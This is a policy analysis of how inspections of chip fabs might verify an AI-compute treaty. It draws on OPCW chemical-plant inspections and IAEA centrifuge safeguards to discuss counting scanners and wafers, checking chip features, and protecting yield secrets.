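The OPCW grades problems at three levels. The lowest, "gather further information", covers clerical errors, which are most of what inspectors find. The company corrects these in its next declaration. The middle grade is an "issue requiring further attention". UKNA's examples include a plant that should have been declared but wasn't, an undeclared listed chemical, and production figures that are badly wrong. The government normally has to correct and resubmit the declaration. The highest grade is an "uncertainty".

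| Result | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections | 241 | 200 |
| Inspections that produced an issue requiring further attention | 13 (5 percent) | 11 (6 percent) |
| Inspections that called for further information | 180 (75 percent) | 108 (54 percent) |
| Inspections at plants that turned out not to qualify | 5 | 3 |

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2024. In 2018 its inspectors achieved their aims at every inspection, which would rule out an uncertainty as UKNA describes it. According to OPCW (2013), there were also none in 2012, though 19 of that year's 219 industry inspections led to issues requiring further attention.

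In 2018, 13 inspections had such issues. Nine were among the 42 inspections of Schedule 2 sites, or about one in five, and three were among the 169 OCPF inspections. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Schedule 2 companies are more careless, since they have more to declare, and so more to get wrong, and inspectors spend longer checking.

The fall in minor errors may mean that companies are filling in their forms better. It could also reflect the shift towards repeat visits, because UKNA says small discrepancies are especially common at first inspections. The totals don't distinguish between the two explanations.

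### What a clean record can prove

The OPCW carried out 3,803 industry inspections between 1997 and the end of 2018, and its yearly figures bring the total to about 4,960 by the end of 2025. It has never publicly reported that a routine inspection of a civilian plant uncovered weapons activity. Individual inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check each case. But the Director-General would have to tell the Executive Council about evidence that a country had broken the treaty, and such a discovery would be hard to keep secret.

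The record is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse of declared plants, if inspectors would notice it. By the end of 2018 they had visited 1,895 different OCPF sites, equivalent to about 44 percent of the 4,264 open to inspection that year, although some of the visited sites had probably closed or dropped off the list. If six of the 4,264 had been making weapons the whole time and the OPCW had chosen its sites at random, the chance of missing all six would be about 3 percent, assuming that every visit to one of them would have exposed it. The chance rises to 22 percent if inspectors would have spotted the misuse only half the time, and to 76 percent if they would have spotted it one time in ten.

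Nobody knows which of these detection rates is most accurate, because the OPCW has no known cases to check them against. A plant that made a weapon agent in one short campaign would be harder to catch than the calculation assumes, since inspectors would probably arrive months before or after the campaign. An OCPF also has five days to clean its equipment and tidy its files. But a cover-up would have to involve the operators, laboratory staff and bookkeepers, who would all have to give the inspectors the same story.

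The clean record is least informative about governments that run secret programmes, because they have little reason to use a declared commercial plant when they can build their own. Syria's programme relied on a state body, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, and the OPCW inspects two of the centre's sites under a special decision that lets inspectors into every room. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, Barzah. The chemical belongs to a group that includes nerve agent precursors and breakdown products. By November 2024, after eight more rounds of inspections, Assad's government still had not given them an explanation that would let them close the case.

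Years of questions from a dedicated OPCW team led Syria to amend its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and activities involving six warfare agents that it had left out.

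## How an inspection of a fab could run

No treaty provides for inspections of chip fabs, so this section describes a hypothetical visit to the imaginary logic fab from the declaration above, which has 22 EUV scanners in two cleanroom buildings. The visit follows the order of an OPCW inspection, with a briefing, a tour, a records review and a report. The inspectors check capacity, the number of AI chips and agreed features, as the proposals call for.

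Inspectors in a fab could do little of what they do at a chemical plant, where they can walk up to a reactor, read a gauge and ask an operator to draw a sample.

### What the cleanroom allows

A person walking around a cleanroom sheds millions of particles of skin and fibre a minute, and a single particle on a wafer can ruin a die. Staff and visitors therefore spend ten to twenty minutes putting on hoods, suits, boots and gloves and passing through an air shower. Phones, pencils and ordinary paper stay outside. Inspectors would have to write on lint-free paper or a tablet the plant had cleaned, and get any instrument approved long before the visit. A plant would probably accept at most two or three inspectors on the floor at a time.

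Inspectors could learn little from the outside of the machines, which are closed cabinets with a nameplate, a status light and a port where wafer carriers dock. They couldn't open a carrier by hand without risking the 25 wafers inside. Some fabs have a visitor corridor with windows, where inspectors could look along the rows of machines without changing into cleanroom suits, much like the drive-round tour of a chemical site. But the company chose where to put the windows, and they overlook only a few bays.

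Watching production wouldn't help much either. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month has about 6,000 carriers in progress, at every stage from bare silicon to the last layer of metal. An etching machine may switch from phone processors to AI processors within half an hour. At a foundry, the two probably belong to different customers, both with secrecy clauses in their contracts. A phone company with no stake in the treaty might well object to inspectors examining its wafers, so foundries would have to write inspection into their contracts, or governments override the contracts by law.

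### How inspectors got into centrifuge halls

The closest precedent for inspecting a hall full of secret machines is the inspection of centrifuge plants. These plants concentrate the isotope uranium-235 by feeding uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades. Power stations need a concentration of up to about 5 percent, but with enough time or different piping, the same machines can reach the 90 percent suited to a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore wanted to see inside the halls. The owners had good reason to keep people out, because in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, had taken centrifuge designs home to Pakistan for its bomb programme.

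In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from PNNL, an American government laboratory, an IAEA veteran recalls that the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands kept the agency's inspectors out of its halls. They could work outside the halls, but from there they couldn't rule out that the plant was enriching uranium further than it said.

Disagreements of this kind delayed a common approach for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). The project ran from November 1980 to March 1983 and brought together the six countries with a stake in centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned the European centrifuge business but couldn't agree. By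 late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for the Almelo plant on their own. Walker concludes that the partnership slowed the talks, but that it and the limited access it accepted did more against proliferation than a separate Dutch deal would have.

The negotiators had many options. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instruments, places and working arrangements for a planned American plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, and reduced them to ten. In the most intrusive, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the centrifuge halls every week or month. In the least intrusive, they would rarely go in, and detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall would take the measurements. The halls offered the best evidence of cheating and the greatest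 risk of exposing the technology.

The American engineers also considered having plant staff carry a camera round the hall while the inspector waited outside. They rejected the idea because staff could film the wrong place and pass it off as the right one. Fixed cameras seemed workable, since an inspector would know where each one was and what it could see. The engineers stressed that they had not yet shown that any of the ten options would be effective.

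The eventual agreement gave inspectors "limited-frequency unannounced access". They may ask to enter a cascade hall at a random time, and the operator must let them in within two hours. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the expected frequency for plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the usual measure of enrichment capacity. Inspectors would enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year and make 12 to 15 visits outside them to check the uranium going in and out.

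According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, inspectors inside an enrichment plant look at the piping and check for undeclared points where someone could feed in or draw off uranium, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared layout. A plant can set fixed routes that show the pipes but keep the machines' technology out of sight. It should use curtains or covers only when restricting where inspectors go can't protect that technology. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in a store that both the state and the IAEA seal. In 2004, Brazil put panels around its centrifuges at Resende, and the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes and connections.

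### How well the centrifuge rules have worked

Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared plant under full IAEA safeguards. He also notes that inspectors do this work without seeing much of the research behind the centrifuges. In January 2023, inspectors who arrived unannounced at Iran's Fordow plant caught a serious irregularity. Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them.

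But the 1983 agreement concentrated on bomb-grade uranium and on losses from declared stocks. It did not deal with an operator who secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it to the normal level and sent it to a hidden plant for further enrichment. The IAEA began serious work on this problem only in 2005. Boyer, Gordon and Jo calculated that its inspectors were visiting some plants 17 to 21 times a year without any ability to detect such production. A fab inspectorate could make the same mistake if it counted scanners carefully but didn't check what they were printing.

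Since 1996, inspectors have wiped surfaces in centrifuge halls with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories, because highly enriched uranium leaves particles that can last for years. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A fab that made too many AI chips would leave no similar traces, so inspectors would have to catch the overproduction as it happened or find it in the records.

A small enrichment plant needs weeks to make enough material for a bomb, which gives inspectors time to detect it. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) conclude in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* that unannounced visits can detect bomb-grade production only if making enough for a bomb takes 20 to 30 days. Large plants can make it faster, so the paper recommends instruments that run without an inspector present.

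The 2006 paper has a simple formula for the chance that random visits coincide with cheating:

P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

T is the number of days the evidence is in the plant, T₀ is the number of days in which cheating could happen, and r is the number of visits. In the paper's example, undeclared cylinders are present for 19 of 351 days, and 13 visits give about a 50 percent chance of finding them.

The share of wafers that inspectors could see in a fab depends on where they look. With seven random visits a year, about six in seven wafers would be on the production line during at least one visit. If finished wafers wait two days at the loading dock, a given wafer has a less than 4 percent chance of being there during a visit. Inspectors would need to recognise AI wafers during production or find some way to watch the dock between visits.

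### An illustrative two-day visit

The inspectorate could keep an office in the country and give two hours' notice, as under the centrifuge rules, so that the fab would have little time to move wafers.

Every morning the fab would list its finished wafers and its scanners in a "mailbox", a sealed computer whose past entries it can't alter. Some nuclear plants already declare their stocks this way, and Boyer and colleagues suggested extending the method to enrichment plants. They also proposed cameras that switch on when the inspectorate announces a visit, to record anything the operator removes before the team gets in. At the fab, these cameras would cover the loading docks.

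Fab staff get two hours' notice, which they use to switch off screens and cover labels along an agreed route. Three inspectors then arrive, a technician, an accountant and a chip engineer. After a short briefing, the technician and the engineer put on cleanroom suits and walk through the lithography bays, where they read the serial numbers on 22 scanners and compare them with the fab's list and ASML's delivery records. They then go to the floor below, which houses pumps and power supplies. The laser that powers an EUV scanner's light source usually stands there too, so 22 scanners should have 22 lasers. Counting the lasers gives the inspectors a second check on the number of scanners and reveals almost nothing about how the fab makes its chips.

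The technician also looks for scanners where there should be none. Suppose the site has 40 other rooms large enough for one. If inspectors pick ten at random on each visit, they have a 25 percent chance of opening the room that holds a hidden scanner, and an 87 percent chance over seven visits. The company can clear people and papers out of these rooms and cover other machines, as long as nothing under a cover is as large as a scanner, which is about the size of a bus.

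This is easy compared with the rest of the visit. The IAEA requires a similar item-by-item list of nuclear material, with the type, quantity and location of each item. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) applies the idea to hardware in data centres but rates it as hardly feasible at present, because no authority could demand the lists. A list of 22 scanners would be much shorter, but an authority would still need the power to demand it.

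The engineer spends the afternoon checking that wafers declared to hold phone or network chips really do. The team picks 20 carriers at random from the fab's list of work in progress, and the fab sends them to a measuring station that the inspectorate has installed and sealed. The station opens each carrier in clean air and photographs one wafer, but displays only the length and width of its dies. Inspectors would notice an H100-sized die among phone processors without ever seeing the circuit.

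If 5 percent of the carriers declared as ordinary chips held AI processors, a random draw of 20 would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one. If the share were 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent on one visit and about 76 percent over seven. Even 1 percent of 6,000 carriers would hold 1,500 wafers, enough for about 90,000 H100-sized dies before losses. The plant could also evade a check of die size by making AI chips from small dies. AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator, spreads its computing over eight dies, each about the size of a phone processor. Inspectors could not identify such products by die size, so they would have to compare the pattern on the die with an approved image or follow the wafers to the packaging plant.

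Meanwhile, the accountant goes through the production and shipping records in a meeting room to see whether the wafer counts add up, without learning the yield. The inspectors draft their report on the second day, and the company checks it for secrets before anyone signs it.

| | Capacity | Number of AI chips | Agreed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Areas** | Lithography bays, the floor below, other large rooms | Carrier stores, test floor, loading dock | Mask store, packaging and test plants |
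| **Objects and records** | EUV scanners, delivery records | Wafers in progress, production and shipping records | Design files, photomasks, finished chips |
| **What the plant could withhold** | Other machines, screens, exposures per wafer | Recipes, yields, customers' names | Mask patterns and the rest of the design |
| **Evidence in its place** | Count of lasers, ASML's records, exposures per wafer as a range | Die size only, code numbers for customers | Match or no match with a sealed reference, working test of the feature |
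| **How a cheat might get through** | Overstating the exposures each wafer needs, which makes capacity look smaller | Small AI dies, or wafers that leave between visits | A hidden way to switch the feature off after the test |

At plants without EUV scanners, such as SMIC's, the older lithography machines also make ordinary chips, so counting them would be a less reliable way to estimate how many AI processors the plant can make.

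### Checking a feature inside the chip

The treaty might require every AI chip to report roughly where it is. In one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, several servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else. The method therefore depends on circuits in the design, on a key inside each chip and probably on software that the chip loads later. Inspectors who checked only that the circuits were present could miss a list of copied keys at the packaging plant.

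Inspectors could look for the circuits on the photomasks. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, each about 15 centimetres square, which the plant keeps in sealed boxes. The lines on a mask are far too fine to see with the naked eye. Even under a microscope, they differ from the customer's drawing because engineers deliberately distort the pattern so that it prints correctly. The fab keeps these distortions secret, so inspectors would need confidential information from both the fab and its customer to read a mask.

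Mask makers already use machines that compare a finished mask with the file it was made from and list the differences. Inspectors could choose a mask and a small area of it at random, and have the machine compare that area with a sealed copy of the approved file. They would see only the number of differences. But the machine belongs to the plant, which could load a different file or show the result of an earlier run. Gordon and colleagues rejected staff-carried cameras in centrifuge halls for much the same reason. The inspectorate would need to control the plant's machine or buy its own, which would cost tens of millions of dollars.

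Inspectors could avoid the masks by comparing finished chips with a reference sample. Experts from both sides would approve a design, set aside some chips that match it, and later take random chips apart layer by layer to compare them under an electron microscope. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried a related method on four chips. They compared microscope images with design files in which colleagues had secretly planted 40 discrepancies, and found all but three. Those three were in the most advanced chip, which used 28-nanometre technology, several generations behind current AI processors. Other researchers had shown a decade earlier that someone could sabotage a circuit by changing only the impurities in a few transistors, without altering its visible layout.

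Taking chips apart destroys them, but this is affordable at perhaps $30,000 a chip. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the images would give a rival much of the design. Firms such as TechInsights already sell images of chips, but the inspectorate's would be more complete and would be made before the chips went on sale. The chip's designer would have to trust the laboratory, and a state that suspected the designer might not trust the same laboratory.

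At the packaging plant, inspectors could pick finished accelerators, switch them on and test whether they report their location correctly. Inspectors would learn little from these tests about how the fab made the chips. If 1 percent of the chips lacked location reporting, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors could also check that each chip creates its own cryptographic key internally, so that nobody at the plant holds a copy.

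Testing whether the feature works can't reveal a hidden command that switches it off, and it covers only the chips that reach that plant. If a state diverted wafers to a secret packaging line, inspectors at the declared plant could test chips for years without finding a fault. The fab and packaging checks depend on each other because the inspectorate needs to know that every AI wafer leaving the fab arrives at the declared plant.

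The least intrusive option is to accept a certificate from the manufacturer that its chips have the feature. This costs almost nothing and exposes no secrets. How far the certificate can be trusted depends on who would have to lie. When an American firm designs a chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it, a false certificate would probably require people at both companies to take part, and any of them could report it. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes a useful check on chip production. When Huawei designs a chip and SMIC makes it, both companies answer to the government that might be cheating, and few employees would dare to speak up.

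A sensible treaty would probably require certificates from everyone and rely mainly on tests at the packaging plant. Inspectors could check masks and take chips apart only for new designs, which appear every year or two, and when a test gives an odd result. Nobody has tried this combination, and it might well fail against a state willing to spend billions on a hidden switch.

### Cameras and gates between visits

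The proposals for fabs fill the long gaps between visits with permanent monitoring, but they give little detail on where to put the equipment. Cameras throughout the cleanroom would be a poor choice. They would mostly record carriers moving along rails, without showing what is inside. Over months they would also record each new machine and layout change, which is more than an inspector could remember, and someone could steal the recordings.

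A few fixed cameras pointed at the scanners would reveal less and be more useful. They would show whether anyone had added or removed a scanner, so inspectors could skip that part of the tour and spend the time on wafers. The IAEA guide advises designers to plan for monitoring equipment from the start, because fitting it later can be difficult and expensive. Fabs under construction can still do this, but an operating fab might have to stop work near its most valuable machines to install cameras.

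The loading docks are the best place for a camera. It would record sealed boxes and trucks, and covering the labels would protect customers' names. The camera would detect the removal of a batch at night, which inspectors visiting seven times a year would almost certainly miss.

Baker's permanent watch on the gates would cover every other way out, but a fab's gates are harder to monitor than a missile factory's. Inspectors couldn't open a box of wafers at the gate without ruining them. They could weigh the box (25 wafers weigh a little over three kilograms), but AI wafers weigh the same as any others. An inspector or a sealed device would have to identify the wafers inside the plant and seal the box, and the gate staff would then check the seal. Without that step, gate monitoring could confirm how many boxes left but not what they contained.

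Missing even one box would matter, because a box holds about 1,500 H100-sized dies. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If only half the dies in a box worked, they would still exceed that limit more than 40 times over, although the thief would also need memory and a packaging line.

The mailbox is cheaper than constant monitoring. The fab would hold finished wafers for some days after declaring them, so that inspectors on a random visit could still find them there. For an enrichment plant, Boyer, Gordon and Jo paired 14 visits a year with a 14-day hold, and 6 visits with a 32-day hold. They judged that 10 to 14 visits would suit both the operator and the inspectorate. Fab owners would dislike holding stock more than uranium companies do. At an illustrative $18,000 a wafer, even a one-week hold at a fab making 50,000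 wafers a month would tie up about $200 million of stock and delay every customer by a week.

Permanent equipment also produces data that owners may want to keep inside the plant. In a 2010 paper, Boyer and colleagues describe a system in which the equipment sends headquarters only a coloured status signal each day. Green means all is well, and yellow, orange and red mark increasingly serious losses of data. Inspectors would see the underlying records less often. This protects the operator's daily figures, but Boyer and colleagues note that a green signal doesn't prove that the equipment did its job. They estimate that four to seven unannounced visits a year would be enough to service it and check for tampering, close to the seven assumed here.

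In a large plant, a breakdown would leave a lot of material unverified. At the largest enrichment plant in one study, one complete failure under weekly reporting would let 96 cylinders pass without verification. The equivalent for a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month is about 11,500 wafers. A treaty would need to state in advance what happens after a failure, for example that the fab must hold its shipments until inspectors have counted the wafers on site.

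Owners can also switch the cameras off. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as Baker describes, the IAEA was to monitor continuously the places where Iran made centrifuges, much as an AI treaty might monitor chip production. In 2021 Iran stopped handing over the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Other governments knew at once that something had changed, but the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and couldn't reconstruct the number afterwards.

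## Checking quantities without revealing process secrets

On the illustrative fab visit, an accountant has to confirm that the wafer counts add up without learning the yield, which is the share of dies that work. OPCW inspectors do a similar job at Schedule 2 plants, where they audit a company's records to check whether any of a dangerous chemical is missing. Fabs are harder to audit because many of their dies don't work, and yield is one of the figures they most want to hide.

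### Balancing the books for a dangerous chemical

Whatever enters a plant must leave it, get used up or still be there, and inspectors check this by drawing up a material balance. India's NACWC tells companies that inspectors use records of production, consumption, sales and purchases, and only for products that the inspection covers. The table shows one year at an imaginary plant that makes thiodiglycol and mixes most of it into its own inks.

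| Item | Tonnes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 40 | Previous stock count |
| Bought from other companies | 10 | Invoices and delivery notes |
| Produced | 500 | Batch records |
| Mixed into inks | 300 | Batch records |
| Sold within the country | 120 | Invoices and shipping records |
| Exported | 80 | Customs papers |
| Lost in waste and cleaning | 8 | Waste analyses |
| Stock that should remain on 31 December | 42 | Calculation |
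| Stock measured on 31 December | 39 | Tank gauges and a count of drums |

Three tonnes are missing, about half a percent of the 550 tonnes the plant had to account for.

OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) has a similar table for inspectors to fill in for each year under review, with declared figures beside verified ones. Governments don't declare how much a site has in stock or how much it buys and sells within the country, so inspectors have to work out these amounts at the plant. The table has no line for losses, so a company whose figures don't add up has to explain the gap. OPCW's advice to companies lists calibration problems and the destruction of some of the chemical as possible causes, and recommends that companies calculate the balance before the inspectors arrive.

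A flow meter that reads 1 percent high would overstate this plant's production by about 5 tonnes, which is more than enough to explain the gap. But three tonnes of thiodiglycol could make roughly three tonnes of mustard gas. A balance can't rule out a diversion smaller than its measurement errors, so inspectors also check the detailed records behind the totals. They compare yearly summaries with batch records, daily stock figures and control screens to see whether the company's system is reliable. They also check purity certificates, because 100 tonnes of a 90 percent solution contain only 90 tonnes of the chemical.

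A company could also leave a secret batch out of every record, and the table would still balance. Inspectors therefore check how much the plant could have made and which raw materials it used. Suppose a plant normally uses 0.8 tonnes of a raw material to make a tonne of product. If it bought 500 tonnes of the material and reported 500 tonnes of product, the company would have to explain what happened to the remaining 100 tonnes, which is enough to make another 125 tonnes of product.

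Inspectors need the figure of 0.8 for this, and it shows that the plant converts 90 percent of the material, the chemical equivalent of a fab's yield. But textbooks give the theoretical minimum, and a bulk plant that wasted much more than its rivals would soon lose money. Inspectors can therefore assume a fairly narrow range even if the company keeps the exact figure secret. They can't do this for a new AI processor, because its yield might be 30 percent or 80 percent.

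### Why most plants escape this audit

Inspectors at OCPFs can't draw up such a balance. Under FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, their particular aim is to confirm that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals, and they see records only if both sides agree it would help. Since the plant declared its output only as a range, one production summary may be enough to confirm that range.

The treaty doesn't need more detail, because a missing tonne of ordinary solvent doesn't mean that a weapon ingredient is missing. But this lack of detail makes most OPCW inspections a poor guide to counting chips. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2025, inspectors had to verify exact amounts only in the 60 at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites. At Schedule 1 sites, they may weigh each container, subtract its empty weight and compare the result with the records. If they check only some of the containers,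 they must record how they chose them.

### Samples that show only the matches

Records can't prove what is in a tank, so inspectors may ask for a sample. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which reproduces the treaty, sampling at Schedule 2 plants "shall be undertaken" to check for undeclared listed chemicals, while at OCPFs it is optional. In practice, it is rare everywhere. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reported that inspectors had completed all six sampling missions planned for 2025, the same number as in 2024. Even if all six took place at Schedule 2 sites, they covered only about one in eight of the 49 inspections there that year. Sampling requires a larger team and a lot of equipment, and it takes time that inspectors could spend on records.

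Plant staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the plant can keep a portion for its own tests. The inspectors' main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, where the ingredients separate because they travel at different speeds. The spectrometer breaks each ingredient into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software then identifies each ingredient by comparing its fragment pattern with a library of known substances.

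In normal use, the analysis software shows every ingredient in a sample, including impurities that could help a rival work out the plant's raw materials and catalysts. OPCW inspectors can instead run it in a restricted mode, often called "blinded", which checks the sample against a library of listed chemicals and related substances and displays only the matches. If the plant's declaration is accurate, the screen should show only declared chemicals.

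The restricted mode recognises only the chemicals in its library. A library of listed chemicals would have missed the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, because the treaty's members did not add that family of agents to Schedule 1 until 2019. The software can also mistake a harmless substance for a listed one, and the OPCW form requires inspectors to report such false positives and how they ruled them out. To clear up a false match, a company might have to show inspectors more of the analysis than the restricted mode displays. The form also has a table for equipment that either side wants left behind or destroyed, which helps if a company worries that an instrument has stored company data.

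An outside laboratory could settle an unclear result, but it could also analyse everything else in the sample. At OCPFs, inspectors can send samples away only if the inspected country agrees. The United States doesn't let samples from its territory go to foreign laboratories, a condition the Senate set when it approved the treaty in 1997. An American laboratory could still analyse them, but other governments would then have to trust the inspected country's own scientists. Taiwan and South Korea would probably want the same rule for wafers.

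### From wafers to working chips

Wafers are easier to account for than liquids. Each one has a serial number, which a laser marks near the edge, so counting involves no measuring error. One month's AI wafers at an imaginary fab might balance like this:

| Item | Wafers |
|---|---|
| In progress on 1 June | 30,000 |
| Started in June | 10,200 |
| Scrapped in June | 200 |
| Finished and sent to packaging | 10,000 |
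| In progress on 30 June | 30,000 |

These figures don't reveal the yield. But an AI treaty would track chips, so inspectors would also need to know how many dies fit on a wafer and how many of them work. Engineers estimate this with two standard formulas:

Gross dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

Yield ≈ e^(−A·D)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, A is the area of a die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. The gross figure is the wafer's area divided by the die's, minus an allowance for incomplete dies at the edge. The yield formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single defect ruins a die, so larger dies fail more often.

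With a 300-millimetre wafer and an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the formulas give these results:

| | AI processor, 814 mm² | Phone processor, 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies per wafer | 63 | 640 |
| Yield | 44 percent | 90 percent |
| Good dies per wafer | 28 | 579 |

Real AI processors have higher yields than this because they include spare parts. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing blocks but the product uses at most 132, so several can fail without ruining the chip. If defects were fatal on only 40 percent of the die's area, the yield would rise to 72 percent, and a wafer would give 45 good dies.

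If an inspector assumed 28 working dies per wafer when the true figure was 45, the fab could keep 17 unreported dies from every wafer, or 170,000 from 10,000 wafers. Inspectors therefore can't calculate the yield from outside and have to rely on the plant's own figures. The examples below assume 28 working dies per wafer.

### Two figures that give away the yield

Suppose the fab reports 10,000 finished AI wafers and the packaging plant reports 280,000 working processors. A chip maker might not mind disclosing either figure alone, but anyone with both can work out the yield by buying the processor and measuring its die. At that die size, 10,000 wafers hold 630,000 dies, so the yield is 44 percent.

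Applying the yield formula in reverse gives 0.1 defects per square centimetre. That figure is more useful to a rival than the yield, because it describes the fab's process and not just one product. The rival could use it to estimate that phone processors made with the same process have a yield of about 90 percent, even if the phone company has nothing to do with the treaty. Spare blocks make the calculation less accurate, but a company that designs similar chips could correct for them.

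If the fab reported its wafer count as a range wide enough to hide its yield, the range would be too wide for inspectors to check for missing wafers. If it declared 8,000 to 12,000 wafers, inspectors could only place the yield between 37 and 56 percent, but they wouldn't notice if a thousand wafers went missing.

### How 200 wafers could disappear

Suppose the inspectors know the yield and use it, with a count of working processors, to check that all 10,000 wafers reached the packaging plant. If the fab had diverted 200 wafers, containing about 5,600 good dies, the packaging plant would report 274,400 working processors instead of 280,000.

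An error of one percentage point in the inspectors' yield figure would change the expected number of good dies by 6,300, which is more than the fab stole. The theft would look like a drop in yield from 44.4 to 43.6 percent, which is ordinary in a slightly bad month.

Longer records would make diversion easier to detect. If a fab's yield without diversion varies at random by about a percentage point from month to month, its twelve-month average varies by only about 0.3 points, so a steady loss of 0.9 points would be detectable. But inspectors would need to know the yield without diversion to make the comparison. If a fab had diverted 200 wafers a month from the start, the lower yield would look normal, and the fab would collect about 67,000 good dies a year.

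Inspectors avoid this problem if they track wafers by serial number instead of inferring the number of wafers from the number of chips. The fab would then have to record the 200 wafers as scrap or keep them out of the records. Inspectors could ask to see the pieces of scrapped wafers, with their serial numbers, before the fab destroyed them. To look for unrecorded wafers, they could compare the fab's figures with deliveries from the few companies that make most of the world's blank wafers.

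That comparison would be less precise than the comparison with ASML's delivery records, because fabs run many wafers just to test their machines and reuse some of them. If the hypothetical fab used 2,000 test wafers a month, 200 secret wafers would equal only a tenth of that number, so inspectors would have to account for test wafers as well.

### Counting at the packaging plant

The packaging plant is the best place to count AI chips, because each accelerator is complete and easy to recognise there. Inspectors counting them could not work out the yield unless they also knew how many wafers had arrived. The inspectorate could therefore send separate teams to the fab and the packaging plant and forbid them to share totals.

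The teams would still need to find out whether any wafers had gone missing on the way to the packaging plant. The fab could put the serial number of every finished AI wafer in its sealed mailbox. Inspectors at the packaging plant would draw 100 numbers at random and ask to see those wafers. If 2 percent of the wafers had never arrived, the sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have a chance of over 99 percent. Neither team would need to know how many dies on a wafer worked.

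The inspectors would have to see the wafers before the packaging plant sawed them up, since a dishonest plant could forge arrival records, so the plant might have to hold wafers for a few days. The check would be less reliable where one government controlled both the fab and the packaging plant, because the fab could leave wafers off the list and the packaging plant could process them in secret. The inspectors would then also have to check the fab's production line and its supply of blank wafers.

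### Counting and weighing the rejects

Inspectors could also account for the dies that failed. If 280,000 of the 630,000 dies on the 10,000 wafers worked, there should be 350,000 rejects. If 200 wafers were missing, 12,600 good and bad dies would be unaccounted for, more than twice the number of good dies stolen. This check doesn't depend on an estimate of the yield, but it reveals the yield to whoever does it.

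Weighing the rejects would be quicker than counting them but would not keep their number secret. A die of this size from a full-thickness wafer weighs about 1.5 grams, so 350,000 rejects would weigh a little over 500 kilograms, and anyone could work out the number from the weight. Weighing is also easier to cheat. The plant could replace the missing 12,600 dies, which would weigh less than 19 kilograms, with about 150 broken blank wafers. Many plants also grind wafers thinner before packaging, which would change the expected weight.

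Testing a sample of the rejects would be more useful. A dishonest plant could label working dies as faulty and take them out with the waste. Suppose 5,600 of the 350,000 rejects actually worked, as many as on the 200 stolen wafers. If inspectors had the plant retest 200 dies chosen at random from sealed bins, the chance of finding at least one working die would be 96 percent. Inspectors would see only whether each die passed or failed, and wouldn't need to know how many were in the bins.

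This check relies on the plant's own testing machine and the designer's test program, and someone could rig either one. Inspectors could slip in a few dies they know are good and see whether the machine passes them. The plant would also have to destroy its rejects in front of a camera or an inspector, much as makers of bank-card chips already track their rejects until they are destroyed.

### Reading the figures without taking them away

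OPCW inspectors hand back the records they review, and the OPCW form lists those they returned. This protects a company well when the secret is long and complicated, because few people could memorise a year's batch records or the 615 steps of a memory process.

Yield is a single number, so an inspector who glanced at it could remember it for years. Showing the inspector only part of the data wouldn't help much. One box of 25 wafers holds 1,575 AI dies, and if defects fall at random, the share of working dies in that box would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the fab's true yield. Batches vary, so the estimate would be a little rougher in practice, but still useful to a rival.

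A fab could let inspectors read wafer counts and serial numbers on site but keep the number of good dies off the screen, since they would not need that figure at the fab.

### Machines that answer yes or no

A sealed computer could run the checks that involve the number of good dies. The two plants would enter the serial number of every wafer and the number of good and rejected dies it gave. The computer would check that each wafer had arrived and that its good and rejected dies added up to 63, then show a green or red light. Inspectors would learn whether the records were consistent, but not the yield.

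Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on similar instruments for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons. A light would show whether the plutonium met agreed conditions, while the measurements stayed hidden inside the machine. The specialists built and demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never used them for real inspections.

The questions have to be fixed in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a number. If inspectors could choose their questions freely, they could ask whether the yield was above 50 percent, then above 25 or 75, and halve the range each time. Seven answers would narrow the yield to within one percentage point.

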